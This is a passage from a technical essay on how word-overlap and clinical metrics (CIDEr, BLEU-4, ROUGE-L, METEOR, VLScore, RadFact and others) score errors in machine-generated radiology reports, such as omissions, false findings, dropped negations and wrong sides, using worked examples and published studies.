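3. For each n, compute the cosine similarity between the candidate's weights and the reference's weights. This means multiplying the two weights of each shared n-gram, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of each text's sum of squared weights. The result is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common.
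4. Average over the references, then over n = 1 to 4.

An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image has an IDF of ln 1, or zero, so it doesn't count. This works well for photographs. "A" and "standing" could appear in a caption for almost any picture, whereas "cow" appears in few captions because few photographs show cows. A collection of chest X-rays has much less variety, since every image shows a heart and two lungs.

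### A worked example with invented counts

The single-word part of CIDEr (n = 1) can be calculated by hand, using the number of reports in the collection that contain each word. The counts below are invented to resemble a collection of 1,000 reference reports in which most patients have neither a pneumothorax nor an effusion and most radiologists write that down.

| Words | Reports (invented, of 1,000) | IDF |
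|---|---|---|
| is | 980 | 0.02 |
| heart, no, are | 950 | 0.05 |
| pneumothorax, lungs | 900 | 0.11 |
| normal, effusion | 850 | 0.16 |
| size | 800 | 0.22 |
| clear | 600 | 0.51 |
| right | 420 | 0.87 |
| left | 400 | 0.92 |
| small, large, acute | 200 | 1.61 |
| rib, fracture | 50 | 3.00 |
| tiny | 20 | 3.91 |

No word occurs twice in any version, so TF is the same for all words of a text and cancels out of the cosine. The squared IDFs of the reference's words sum to 3.82. Version 3 has "right" instead of "left", so its squared IDFs sum to 3.74, and those of the words it shares with the reference sum to 2.98. The score is 2.98 / √(3.82 × 3.74), or 0.79.

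| Version | Change | CIDEr, single words only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | same statements in reverse order | 1.00 |
| 2 | "tiny" for "small" | 0.16 |
| 3 | wrong side | 0.79 |
| 4 | omission | 0.31 |
| 5 | false finding | 0.39 |
| 6 | omission and false finding | 0.04 |
| 7 | false pneumothorax | 0.77 |

The description with the harmless word "tiny" scores 0.16, about a fifth of the score for the one that puts the effusion on the wrong side and far below the score for the one with the false pneumothorax. "Tiny" is rare, so it dominates the candidate's weights, and the reference doesn't contain it. "Left" and "right" are both fairly common, so replacing one with the other lowers the score less.

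Deleting the word "no" is worse because the report then lists a pneumothorax that the patient does not have, yet it still scores 0.9997. Deleting "effusion", the only abnormal finding, gives a score of 0.997.

"Small" supplies 68% of the reference's sum of squares and "left" another 22%, while "effusion" supplies 0.7% and "no" less than 0.1%, because of how radiologists write. They routinely state that there is no pneumothorax because missing one is dangerous, so "pneumothorax" appears in nearly every report and its weight falls almost to zero. A condition's name therefore tends to get less weight the more important the condition is to rule out.

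Counting pairs and longer runs of words reduces this effect somewhat. Deleting "no" creates the pair "normal pneumothorax", which is presumably rare, so the two-word part of the score would drop. But reversing the order of the statements creates three new pairs where the statements join and breaks most of the longer runs. Across n = 2 to 4, the correct but reordered report would probably lose more than the one missing "no".

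A CIDEr score also depends on the other reports in the collection. If "tiny" appeared in 200 reports instead of 20, version 2 would score 0.32 instead of 0.16, even though the candidate and its reference would be the same.

### No consensus with a single reference

The calculations above assume one reference per X-ray, which is what hospitals produce. The averaging in step 4 therefore has no effect, and CIDEr becomes a weighted comparison with one radiologist's choice of words.

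Suppose a second radiologist had described the same X-ray and written "tiny" where the first wrote "small". Version 2 would then match one reference perfectly and average about 0.58. Version 3 would match neither perfectly, and its score would fall from 0.79 to about 0.42. The extra reference would put the two reports in the right order, so the poor result for "tiny" is partly due to the data rather than the formula.

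In a pilot with 50 photographs, Vedantam and colleagues scored the same pairs of captions with different numbers of references. ROUGE-1 matched human judgments on 63% of the pairs with one reference and 77% with five, where guessing would give 50%. ROUGE-1 and the single-word part of CIDEr both kept improving up to about 50 references. With only five, METEOR beat CIDEr on the photographs, which they attribute to METEOR's looser matching of words. Radiology uses CIDEr with a single reference, the condition for which its inventors had the least evidence.

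More references would not fix every problem. If fifty radiologists described the example X-ray, nearly all would write "no pneumothorax", and so would the radiologists who described the other 999 X-rays, so CIDEr would still give "no" and "pneumothorax" tiny weights.

### What CIDEr-D changes

The same paper also proposes CIDEr-D, a variant that is harder to game. Under plain CIDEr, a caption can sometimes gain by repeating words that are likely to match. CIDEr-D makes four changes. It stops reducing words to stems, so that wrong word forms no longer match. It clips repeated n-grams, much as BLEU does. It multiplies the score by 10, so a perfect caption scores 10 and not 1. And it adds a penalty for any difference in length:

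> Length factor = e^(−d² / 72)

Here d is the difference in length, in words, between the candidate and the reference. The COCO evaluation code, which many radiology papers use, computes CIDEr-D but labels the result "CIDEr".

The length factor suits captions, which averaged 9 to 11 words in the two collections, but reports are longer. In the Indiana University chest X-ray collection, a standard test set, the average report has 32 words and the average sentence has 7 (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Auxiliary signal-guided knowledge encoder-decoder for medical report generation*). If a candidate has one such sentence more or fewer than the reference, the factor is 0.51, which roughly halves the score. A difference of two sentences reduces the score to 7% of its value. The factor is the same whether the missing sentence was "the ribs are intact" or the only abnormal finding. When a radiologist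 lists many normal findings in the reference, every system that omits them scores lower.

### Are the rare words the abnormal ones?

Several groups nevertheless prefer CIDEr for medical reports. *Hybrid Reinforced Medical Report Generation with M-Linear Attention and Repetition Penalty* (2022) calls it the most suitable metric for the task because it was designed for image description. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024), a survey, treats words with high TF-IDF weights as significant. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) argues more convincingly that a system can get a respectable BLEU score by always producing the most common sentences, while CIDEr discounts those sentences.

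After the first round of training, the system built by Li, Liu and colleagues wrote the same report for every patient, and its BLEU-4 was already high. They made CIDEr their main metric, arguing that it gives more weight to the words that differ between reports, and that most of those words describe abnormalities.

The worked example supports their point. Version 4 omits the effusion and scores 0.31 on the single-word part of CIDEr, against 0.717 on BLEU-4 and 0.769 on the 2005 METEOR. If the only question is whether a system writes anything beyond standard sentences about normal findings, CIDEr is probably the best of the four metrics.

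CIDEr works less well as a measure of whether those other words are correct. Version 4 loses its points for omitting "small" and "left", and would lose almost none for omitting "effusion" alone. Weighting words by rarity also doesn't distinguish a rare disease from a rare phrasing. Xu and colleagues observe that n-gram metrics underrate reports whose clinical meaning is intact. CIDEr makes this worse when the unusual word is harmless, like "tiny".

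CIDEr looks stronger on photographs. For the Flickr8k-Expert ratings, Sarto and colleagues list a Kendall's tau of 0.42 for METEOR and 0.44 for CIDEr. The values for BLEU-4 and ROUGE were about 0.31 and 0.32. Sarto and colleagues also list results on FOIL, a test in which one of two captions names a wrong object. CIDEr scored the correct caption higher 85.7% of the time, METEOR 70.1% and BLEU-4 66.2%. But a wrong object in a photograph usually means a wrong noun, and IDF gives nouns high weight when every picture shows something different. In a chest X-ray report, the error may be a missing "no" or "left" written for "right", and IDF gives these common words little weight.

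Li, Liu and colleagues wrote that metrics such as CIDEr cannot evaluate reports reliably, and also asked three radiologists to pick the most accurate of three systems' reports for 200 images from two collections. On chest X-rays, the radiologists preferred the new system in 20% of cases, its closest rival in 19% and the third system in 8%, and saw no difference in the rest. The systems' CIDEr-D scores, in the paper's units, were 324.5, 302.4 and 273.5. CIDEr ranked the systems in the same order as the radiologists, but the new system's 22-point lead over its closest rival corresponds to a difference of one percentage point in preference. BLEU-4 also ranked them in that order, so this comparison gives no reason to choose CIDEr over BLEU-4.

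## Checking whether a score separates missing findings from false ones

A system that misses effusions needs a different fix from one that invents rib fractures, and the two errors put different patients at risk. Comparing the scores of versions 4 (omission), 5 (false finding) and 6 (both) of the example report shows whether a word-overlap score can be used to distinguish such systems.

### Three errors with almost the same BLEU score

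The three versions lose their BLEU-4 points in different parts of the formula:

| Version | Error | Brevity penalty | Mean of the four precisions | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | omission | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.717 |
| 5 | false finding | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| 6 | omission and false finding | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

Version 4 contains only words from the reference, in the same order, so all its precisions are 1. It has nine words and the reference has twelve, so its whole loss comes from the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 12/9). Version 5 is longer than the reference and has no brevity penalty. It loses points on precision because 4 of its 16 words match nothing in the reference. BLEU multiplies the combined precision by the brevity penalty, and the product doesn't show which of them was low.

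Publishing the brevity penalty next to the score would not help much. Version 6 also omits the effusion, but its brevity penalty is 1 because the words "acute rib fracture" make up exactly the missing length. The penalty shows an omission only when the system writes nothing else in its place.

The size of the drop in an overall score is a poor guide to how serious an error is, because it depends on how many words the error takes up. If version 5 ended in "rib fracture" instead of "acute right rib fracture", its BLEU-4 would rise from 0.722 to 0.839, even though the patient has no fracture with either wording.

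### Swapping the candidate and the reference

ROUGE-L is easier to analyze. When precision and recall count equally, its formula simplifies to

> F1 = 2 × LCS / (c + r)

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, c the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. Swapping the two reports changes neither the LCS nor the sum of the lengths, so F1 stays the same. Clinically, though, the swap turns every omission into a false finding.

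Suppose a second patient has a normal chest, and the radiologist wrote the nine words of version 4. The system wrote all twelve words of the example reference, so it falsely reported a small left effusion. Its F1 is 2 × 9 / 21, or 0.857, the same as version 4, where the system missed a real effusion. Swapping the reference and the generated report never changes F1, so every omission has a corresponding false finding with the same score.

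Plain CIDEr is also symmetric when there is one reference and the word weights stay fixed, because the cosine similarity of two texts doesn't depend on which text comes first. Its single-word part is 0.31 for both the missed effusion and the invented one. BLEU-4 is not exactly symmetric, but its two scores are close, at 0.717 and 0.710. ROUGE-L with the COCO setting is also slightly asymmetric, because it favors recall a little.

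### METEOR's fixed weight on recall

METEOR treats the two errors differently because it weights recall heavily. In the 2005 version, the omission scores 0.769 and the false finding 0.967.

Because of that weight, METEOR penalizes inventions very lightly. A candidate could copy the whole reference, add 36 invented words, enough for nine false findings as long as "acute right rib fracture", and still score 0.769. A candidate whose only error was omitting "small left effusion" once would get the same score. So a reader can't tell even from a METEOR score which error a system made.

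Version 1.5 has the same tilt. If "no" counts as a function word, the omission scores 0.45 and the false finding 0.60.

A hospital might reasonably decide that omissions are worse than false findings, because a radiologist who checks a draft can strike out an invented fracture but may not notice a missing nodule. The right ratio would depend on the finding and on who reads the draft, but METEOR's ratio comes from machine translation.

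### Reporting word precision and recall separately

An obvious repair is to publish precision and recall as two numbers. For versions 4 and 5 this works: the omission has a precision of 9/9 and a recall of 9/12, and the false finding has 12/16 and 12/12. But the same numbers come out when the candidate contains no clinical error at all:

| Change to the reference | Clinical error | Word precision | Word recall |
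|---|---|---|---|
| omit "small left effusion" | omission | 9/9 | 9/12 |
| omit "lungs are clear" | none | 9/9 | 9/12 |
| add "acute right rib fracture" | false finding | 12/16 | 12/12 |
| add "no acute rib fracture" | none | 12/16 | 12/12 |

The two changes marked "none" are not errors under Corbière and colleagues' rule for routine normal statements. Word recall falls equally whether a description omits a disease or a routine normal statement, and word precision falls equally whether it invents a fracture or states that there is no fracture.

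BLEU-4 does worse on the first comparison. Omitting "lungs are clear" from the middle of the report breaks several longer n-grams, so the score is 0.536. Omitting the only abnormal finding, which happens to come at the end, gives a score of 0.717.

Precision and recall become useful when they count findings. Some newer metrics, such as Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch, do this and list omissions and false findings separately.

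### Negation

In a negative finding, a single word decides whether the patient has the disease. The table adds two new changes to three of the seven versions:

| Change to the reference | Meaning | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L F1 | METEOR (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tiny" for "small" (version 2) | harmless | 0.769 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| "no" for "small" | denies the effusion | 0.769 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| "large" for "no" (version 7) | false large pneumothorax | 0.735 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
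| delete "no" | false pneumothorax | 0.743 | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| omit the effusion (version 4) | omission | 0.717 | 0.857 | 0.769 |

"No left effusion" and "tiny left effusion" get identical scores on all three metrics, although the first misses the abnormality and the second describes it correctly. With the invented word counts from the CIDEr example, CIDEr's single-word part gives the incorrect description the higher score, 0.57 against 0.16.

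The false pneumothorax is the most dangerous error in the example, yet it scores higher than the omitted effusion on every metric in the table. Deleting "no" has the same clinical effect and lowers the scores even less, because every remaining word still matches. *RadSight* (2026) points out that n-gram metrics treat a negation like any other word.

BLEU's longer n-grams can link "no" to a finding when the two are close together, as in "no pneumothorax", but radiologists often put one "no" in front of a whole list. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) notes that the negation and the disease can then be too far apart for n-grams of up to four words. In "no evidence of pleural effusion, pulmonary edema or pneumothorax", "pneumothorax" comes eight words after "no", and the only run of four words that includes "no" ends at "pleural". Without "no", the sentence reports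 disease instead of excluding it, but its BLEU-4 against the original is still 0.882 and its ROUGE-L 0.941 when it is scored alone and without punctuation.

In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale, using 599 statements from radiology reports. Each statement had one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it, and the test was which rewrite each metric scored higher against the original. Ties counted as failures. CIDEr scored the rewrite with the right meaning higher in 46.4% of cases, ROUGE-L in 47.2%, BLEU-4 in 48.9% and METEOR in 52.4%. Random guessing would give 50%. GREEN, the LLM judge, was right in 98.0% of cases, so the task was not especially hard.

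Their other experiment used 2,448 hospital reports on X-ray, CT and MRI exams, translated into English. For each report they made five versions with increasingly serious errors. The fourth version changed every abnormal finding to normal. The fifth also changed every normal finding to abnormal, so it missed the same abnormalities as the fourth and added false ones. BLEU-1 nevertheless scored the fifth version higher than the fourth for 65% of the reports, METEOR for 60%, ROUGE-L for 56% and CIDEr for 52%. Yang and colleagues explain that inverting the normal findings brings abnormal words back into the text, where they can match the abnormal words in the reference.

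The metrics did better on the whole series. BLEU-4 ordered 70.7% of all pairs of versions correctly, presumably because versions with more errors usually have more changed words.

### Deleting a sentence about a disease

In *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024) built a test set to compare serious and trivial changes directly. They took the reports for 440 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and altered them by hand in six ways, producing 979 altered reports. Some alterations change a single word that gives a finding's location or severity, but the ones most relevant here remove a whole sentence.

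In 238 cases they deleted a sentence that described a disease. In 119 cases they deleted one that had nothing to do with reading the image, such as a remark that someone had called the nurse. A useful score should drop sharply in the first group and hardly at all in the second. These were the average scores:

| Metric | Irrelevant sentence deleted | Disease sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
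| BLEU-4 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| METEOR | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.85 | 0.85 |

No metric in the table separates the groups by more than 0.01. But CheXpert, a program that compares which of 14 conditions the two reports mention, separated them, with 0.99 for the irrelevant sentences and 0.87 for the diseases. VLScore, the metric that Dawidowicz and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also separated them, with 0.84 and 0.69.

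The scores are probably almost tied because the deleted sentences in the two groups were about equally long. After a pure deletion every remaining word matches, so BLEU-1 equals the brevity penalty, and a value of 0.75 corresponds to losing about 22% of the words. If the disease sentences had been longer, the metrics would have penalized their removal more, and the result would have looked better even though the metrics were no more sensitive to disease.

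Correct reports can score low on the same test set. Dawidowicz and colleagues paired 207 reports that had no abnormal findings with one standard normal report, assembled from the most common sentences in such reports. The two texts in each pair agree clinically, but the average scores were 0.15 for BLEU-4, 0.18 for METEOR and 0.33 for ROUGE-L. A report with its disease sentence removed scored about five times as high on BLEU-4 as a correct report in different words.

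### Serious errors and harmless rewordings

*ReEvalMed* covers other errors as well as deletions. Li and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to rewrite parts of radiology reports, changing one aspect each time, such as location, severity, negation or terminology. Half of the 400 pairs contain a clinically significant error, and the other half contain a harmless difference. The changes were omissions, fabrications (their term for false findings and other invented facts) and inaccuracies. Clinicians checked every pair.

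A metric should score serious errors lower than harmless differences, but all three word-overlap metrics that Li and colleagues tested did the reverse on average. The last two columns below average the four aspects for which they list omissions and fabrications separately: location, severity, description and change over time. All scores are out of 100.

| Metric | Harmless differences | Serious errors | Serious omissions | Serious fabrications |
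|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 41.9 | 78.5 | 74.7 | 84.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 66.0 | 87.9 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| METEOR | 70.2 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 96.9 |

The last two columns fit the formulas. METEOR penalizes fabrications least, with an average drop of only 3 points out of 100, the same as for the invented fracture in version 5. ROUGE-L scores omissions and fabrications almost alike. Each of these averages covers only 40 pairs, and the omitted and invented passages may have differed in length.

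The BLEU gap between serious errors and harmless changes was widest for negation. Serious negation errors averaged 83.0, while harmless changes to a negative statement averaged 24.9. The corresponding averages were 88.7 and 46.6 on ROUGE-L, and 90.6 and 49.2 on METEOR.

### How much the trimmed text matters

These reversals overstate the problem, because Li and colleagues prepared the two halves of the set differently. In the serious pairs they kept much of the surrounding report, so the error was a small change in a long text. In the harmless pairs they cut the surrounding text, sometimes down to the altered phrase. They did this to keep metrics from giving high scores just because most of the text was identical. But a short text with one changed phrase has little overlap, so a word-overlap metric was bound to score the harmless pairs lower.

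In their own examples, a serious negation error turns "No evidence of pneumothorax" into "Pneumothorax is present", and a harmless change turns "No pleural effusion is seen" into "There is no definite pleural effusion". The serious pair shares one word and the harmless pair shares four, so counting shared words would rank these phrases correctly. The ranking reverses only when the serious error is in a long, otherwise identical report. The ten harmless errors in severity have an average BLEU of exactly 0. One of them replaces "Severe cardiomegaly" (a severely enlarged heart) with "Moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly", and a two-word reference can't share a four-word sequence with any text.

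So the difference between 78.5 and 41.9 does not mean that BLEU would score a dangerous report 37 points above a harmless rewording of the same length. The high scores for serious errors are more informative than this difference, because real generated reports also contain ordinary text around their errors.

Other experiments reworded longer texts and still found large penalties for harmless changes:

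- Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, had a language model rephrase chest CT reports from seven systems without changing their clinical content. The scores of BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and one other text-similarity metric fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the system. Nobody independently checked that the rephrasing preserved the facts.
- Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, replaced words in spine MRI reports with synonyms, which lowered BLEU by 14.2%.
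- *CT-FineBench* (2026) compared CT reports containing small errors of location or size with faithful paraphrases. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L again ranked them the wrong way round.

Li and colleagues also sorted rewrites of four reports into five groups, ranging from changes of style to self-contradiction. Every metric they tested, including GREEN, gave a higher average score to reports with one serious error than to reports with minor, harmless errors. They attribute this to the size of the edits, since the harmless changes often altered more words than the serious ones. Scores did fall when the number of serious errors rose from one to about three. Each group had only four reports, so the exact averages mean little, but the pattern is what we would expect from the formulas.

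### Reports that real systems wrote

All these tests use edited text. Schwartz and colleagues also checked the metrics against radiologists' separate counts of omissions and false findings. They took two candidate reports on the same X-ray and asked whether the metric gave the higher score to the one with fewer errors of a given type.

They first used the reports that Yu and colleagues' six radiologists had marked. BLEU-4 gave the higher score to the report with fewer false findings 42.2% of the time and to the one with fewer omissions 49.1% of the time. ROUGE-L did so 46.1% and 51.9% of the time. None of these four rates differs significantly from chance. The candidates in that set are other patients' reports, which Yu and colleagues selected because they scored well on BLEU or one of three other metrics, so they are harder than usual to tell apart by BLEU score.

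Schwartz and colleagues then had two radiologists mark omissions and false findings in 100 reports that two systems, MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad, had written for different patients. The word-overlap metrics did better here. BLEU-4 agreed with the first radiologist on 63.4% of comparisons for omissions, close to the 65.6% agreement between the two radiologists, but on only 47.4% for false findings. The pattern reversed with the second radiologist, with whom BLEU-4 agreed on 53.5% for omissions and 62.7% for false findings. ROUGE-L was similarly uneven.

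BLEU-4 also reliably scores an empty report below a generated one. Schwartz and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's reports with an empty report on 150 exams, and the empty report scored higher only 1.0% of the time, the lowest share for any metric they tested.

So BLEU-4 carries some information about errors in real reports, but the comparison across patients may overstate how much. In Yu and colleagues' set, radiologists counted more errors in longer reports (Kendall's tau 0.546), so a score that depends on length can partly track the error count without detecting any particular error.

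## Checking whether a score notices the wrong side, place or size

BLEU-4 gives the example report a higher score when the effusion is on the wrong side (0.827) than when "tiny" harmlessly replaces "small" (0.769). ROUGE-L and METEOR score the two versions equally. BLEU-4's ranking also depends on where in the report the radiologist mentioned the effusion.

### The position of the changed word

A changed word breaks ten n-grams of one to four words in the middle of a report, but only four at either end. Radiologists have no fixed place for an effusion. The next table moves the statement about it to other places, in the reference and the candidate alike, and makes the same two changes each time:

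| Place of the effusion statement | BLEU-4, wrong side | BLEU-4, "tiny" for "small" |
|---|---|---|
| last, as in the example | 0.827 | 0.769 |
| first | 0.827 | 0.904 |
| second | 0.735 | 0.735 |

A description that names the wrong side can score higher than, lower than or the same as one that uses a synonym, even though the patient and the error are the same. ROUGE-L is 0.917 in all six cases.

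The length of the report matters too. If one word changes in the middle of a report of N words, and no word repeats, then

> BLEU-4 = [(N − 5)(N − 7) / (N(N − 2))]^(1/4)

This gives a score of 0.735 for a 12-word report, 0.916 for a 32-word report (the average length in the Indiana University collection) and 0.974 for a 100-word report. The same wrong side lowers the score about ten times as much in the 12-word report as in the 100-word one.

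Measurements have a further problem, because one size can be written in several ways. Suppose the reference is "3 cm mass in the left upper lobe":

| Candidate | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm mass in the left upper lobe | 0.841 | 0.875 |
| 3.1 cm mass in the left upper lobe | 0.841 | 0.875 |
| 30 mm mass in the left upper lobe | 0.680 | 0.750 |

The third candidate scores lowest because it changes two words, although it gives exactly the right size. The first two tie (if the program keeps "3.1" as one word), although the first contains a clinically significant error and the second is off by only 1 mm.

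### A test with one changed word

Dawidowicz and colleagues tested this on real reports. Besides deleting sentences, they changed single words in chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. In 187 cases they changed the location of a finding, by swapping left and right or by writing, for example, "apical" (at the top of the lung) for "basal" (at the bottom). In 95 cases they changed the severity. For comparison, they replaced an uninformative word such as "the" or "there" with a marker for an unknown word in 133 cases. These are the average scores:

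| Metric | Uninformative word | Location | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| METEOR | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CheXbert | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| VLScore | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L average 0.98 and BLEU-4 averages 0.95, as their formulas predict for any single changed word in a report of about 50 words. METEOR scores are lower but distinguish the changes no better, averaging slightly higher for a wrong location than for a missing "the". The low scores are consistent with METEOR 1.5, which takes about a third off the score when one changed word splits a 50-word report into two chunks.

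The label-based clinical scores also failed. CheXpert and its neural-network successor CheXbert check only which conditions a report mentions, so both gave reports with wrong locations a perfect 1.00. CheXpert did separate deleted disease sentences from irrelevant ones in the previous section, so a metric can detect omissions but still miss a wrong side. RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical terms in two reports and the relations between them, moved in the right direction, but only by 0.04 to 0.05.

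VLScore had the widest gaps, at 0.19 for location and 0.12 for severity. The comparison may be slightly unfair to metrics built on language models, because radiologists don't write markers for unknown words, and the marker may affect these metrics' scores. The marker makes no difference to BLEU and ROUGE, which count all unmatched words the same way.

Other tests found much the same:

- Mahmood, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Automated Radiology Report Quality through Fine-Grained Phrasal Grounding of Clinical Findings*, planted errors in 500 chest X-ray reports. BLEU changed by 0.3 when they reversed or replaced a finding, but by only 0.1 when they altered its location or severity.
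- Palau and colleagues swapped the level of the spine in MRI reports, for example by writing L2-L3 where the reference had L4-L5. BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's numerical representations of their words, fell by 5.3%. It fell by 6.6% when they used harmless synonyms and by 11.5% when they made superficial changes to the report's structure.
- Sharma and colleagues had a language model plant errors in CT reports, mostly wrong sides and reversed negations. One error lowered even GREEN, the LLM judge, by only 0.08. BERTScore fell by about 0.02 after several errors.

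That last result suggests that long reports dilute a single wrong side for newer metrics too, and not just for BLEU.

### Scoring without the image

Even if a metric's score changed sharply when "right" replaced "left", the metric would still only be comparing two texts, and the reference may not establish which side is correct.

If the radiologist wrote "small effusion" without a side, "small left effusion" and "small right effusion" each add one unmatched word, and both get a BLEU-4 of 0.827, whichever side is correct. A candidate that leaves the side out gets 1.000. If the radiologist said "right" by mistake while dictating, a candidate that repeats the mistake scores 1.000, and one that gives the correct side scores 0.827.

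BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr do not take the image as input, so they cannot check a description against it. To test whether a metric uses the image, Schwartz and colleagues scored each report again with another patient's X-ray, repeating the random swap 20 times. The agreement of their metric, RadRef, was 2.0 to 4.1 standard deviations higher with the right X-rays than with the swapped ones, depending on the configuration. The difference would be zero for the four word-overlap metrics, because swapping the X-ray cannot change their scores.

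VLScore does use the image. A model that Dawidowicz and colleagues had trained to match X-rays with their reports turns the image, the reference and the candidate into three points in a space with many dimensions. VLScore is based on the area of the triangle between them:

> VLScore = max(1 − area / C, 0)

The constant C keeps the score between 0 and 1. A small triangle means the three points lie close together, so the score is high. But if the candidate is identical to the reference, two corners coincide and the area is zero wherever the image's point lies. So if the radiologist's report gives the wrong side, a candidate that copies it still gets a perfect score. Adding the image makes VLScore more sensitive to differences between the texts, but a high score does not show that the candidate matches the image.

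### Comparing the side and site in the text

The simplest fix is to compare findings instead of words. A metric can split both reports into findings, pair findings of the same kind, and compare the side, site and size within each pair. In version 3, the two effusions form a pair but their sides differ, so the metric counts one location error. In version 2, the sides agree, and a rule that allows harmless differences in size can accept "tiny". The metric can also convert millimeters to centimeters before comparing measurements.

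GPTRadScore does something similar for CT scans. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *How well do multimodal LLMs interpret CT scans?*, showed several models CT slices with a box drawn around a lesion and asked for a description. GPT-4 then compared each description with a sentence from the original report and graded the body part (such as the liver), the exact location (such as a particular segment of the liver) and the type of lesion separately. The possible grades were correct, partially correct, incorrect and not applicable. The table gives the share of fully correct answers for 500 lesions, next to BLEU-1:

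| Model | BLEU-1 | Body part | Location | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.164 | 46.4% | 17.1% | 44.6% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.160 | 53.5% | 14.0% | 43.2% |
| RadFM | 0.096 | 29.1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| RadFM, further trained on CT findings | 0.203 | 53% | 12.8% | 30% |

The further-trained RadFM had the best BLEU-1, presumably because it had learned how radiologists phrase such sentences, but GPT-4V was more often right about the location and the type. The models are old, so the percentages don't indicate how current systems perform. A developer can still use the separate columns to see that a model usually finds the organ but misses the place within it, which BLEU-1 could not show.

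GPT-4's grades need checking too. For location, they correlated with human grades at between 0.86 and 0.99 for four of the five models, but at only 0.59 for the fifth, LLaVA-Med. The three human graders had PhD-level training in bioinformatics and consulted a clinician and a radiologist.

The spine has a short list of possible locations, so an evaluator can check location without using free text. Palau and colleagues asked models to name the affected discs out of six and compared the answers with radiological gradings. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy discs that a model classifies correctly, was 50% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. At L4-L5, the second-lowest disc, the models caught 70% to 85% of the problems but correctly cleared only 30% to 40% of the healthy discs. This would be expected if the models named the disc where damage is most common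 and made little use of the scan. MedGemma-27B, which had the highest BLEU-4 on the free-text reports, was among these near-random models.

### Comparing boxes on the image

Some systems also draw a box around each finding on the X-ray, which researchers call grounding. An evaluator can then compare the system's box with a radiologist's. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

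Take a reference box of 10 by 10 units, with an area of 100:

| Candidate box | Shared area | Total area | IoU | Share of candidate inside reference | Share of reference inside candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same size, 3 units to the side | 70 | 130 | 0.54 | 70% | 70% |
| same size, 6 units to the side | 40 | 160 | 0.25 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 by 5, fully inside the reference | 25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100% | 25% |
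| same size, in the other lung | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A box on the wrong side gets an IoU of 0, no matter how little the text changed. The second and third boxes get the same IoU, even though one is partly in the wrong place and the other is in the right place but too small.

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid et al., 2024) introduced RadFact together with the MAIRA-2 report-writing model. RadFact separates the two mistakes by using the last two columns of the table instead of IoU. A language model first decides whether the reference report supports each generated sentence. If it does, the sentence's boxes pass when at least half of their pixels lie inside the boxes of the supporting sentences. This test gives a precision, and running it from the reference to the candidate gives a recall. The small box in the third row passes for precision and fails for recall. If two reference sentences, one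 for each side, support "bilateral effusions", RadFact merges their boxes before the comparison.

Bannur and colleagues report two box scores. Grounding precision is the share of reference-supported sentences whose boxes are in the right place. Spatial precision is the share of all generated sentences with boxes that are right in both text and place. On GR-Bench, a private set of American chest X-rays, MAIRA-2 had a grounding precision of 68.8% and a spatial precision of 33.5%. So when the system described a finding correctly, it usually located it correctly too, but only about a third of all the findings it drew boxes for were right in both text and place.

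Grounding precision can mislead on its own, because it can rise when a system gets fewer findings right. When Bannur and colleagues trained an early variant of MAIRA-2 without ordinary reports, the share of its sentences that the reference supported fell from 73.5% to 68.9%, while grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. Presumably the findings it still got right were easier to locate.

### Averaging text and boxes

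Mahmood and colleagues' 2024 paper scores findings and their locations together. Their program converts each sentence into a standard pattern that lists the finding, whether it is present, the anatomical region, the side and the severity. A separate detector draws boxes around 36 anatomical regions on the X-ray, such as the left lung. The program pairs findings of the same kind in the generated and reference reports, then measures the overlap (IoU) between the boxes for the regions they name. The final score is the average of the F1 for the patterns and the mean IoU.

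In version 3, three of the four statements agree, and the two effusions are in regions that don't overlap. If each statement becomes one pattern, the F1, the mean IoU and their average are all 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 0.75. With severity left out of the comparison, the report with the harmless "tiny" scores 1.00, so the two reports are ranked correctly.

This score also reacted much more strongly than BLEU to the planted errors, changing by 0.4 for a wrong location. But the boxes outline the region that a sentence names, not the disease. The program uses the X-ray only to locate named regions such as "left lung", so a correct candidate still loses points if the reference has the wrong side.

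The published averages also contain a mistake. The paper lists combined scores of 0.374 for the system XrayGPT and 0.347 for one based on GPT-4. The text half of each average is labeled F1, but it equals the precision reported elsewhere in the paper for findings with their location. Using the F1 values reported there would give XrayGPT 0.36 and the GPT-4 system 0.37, reversing their order.

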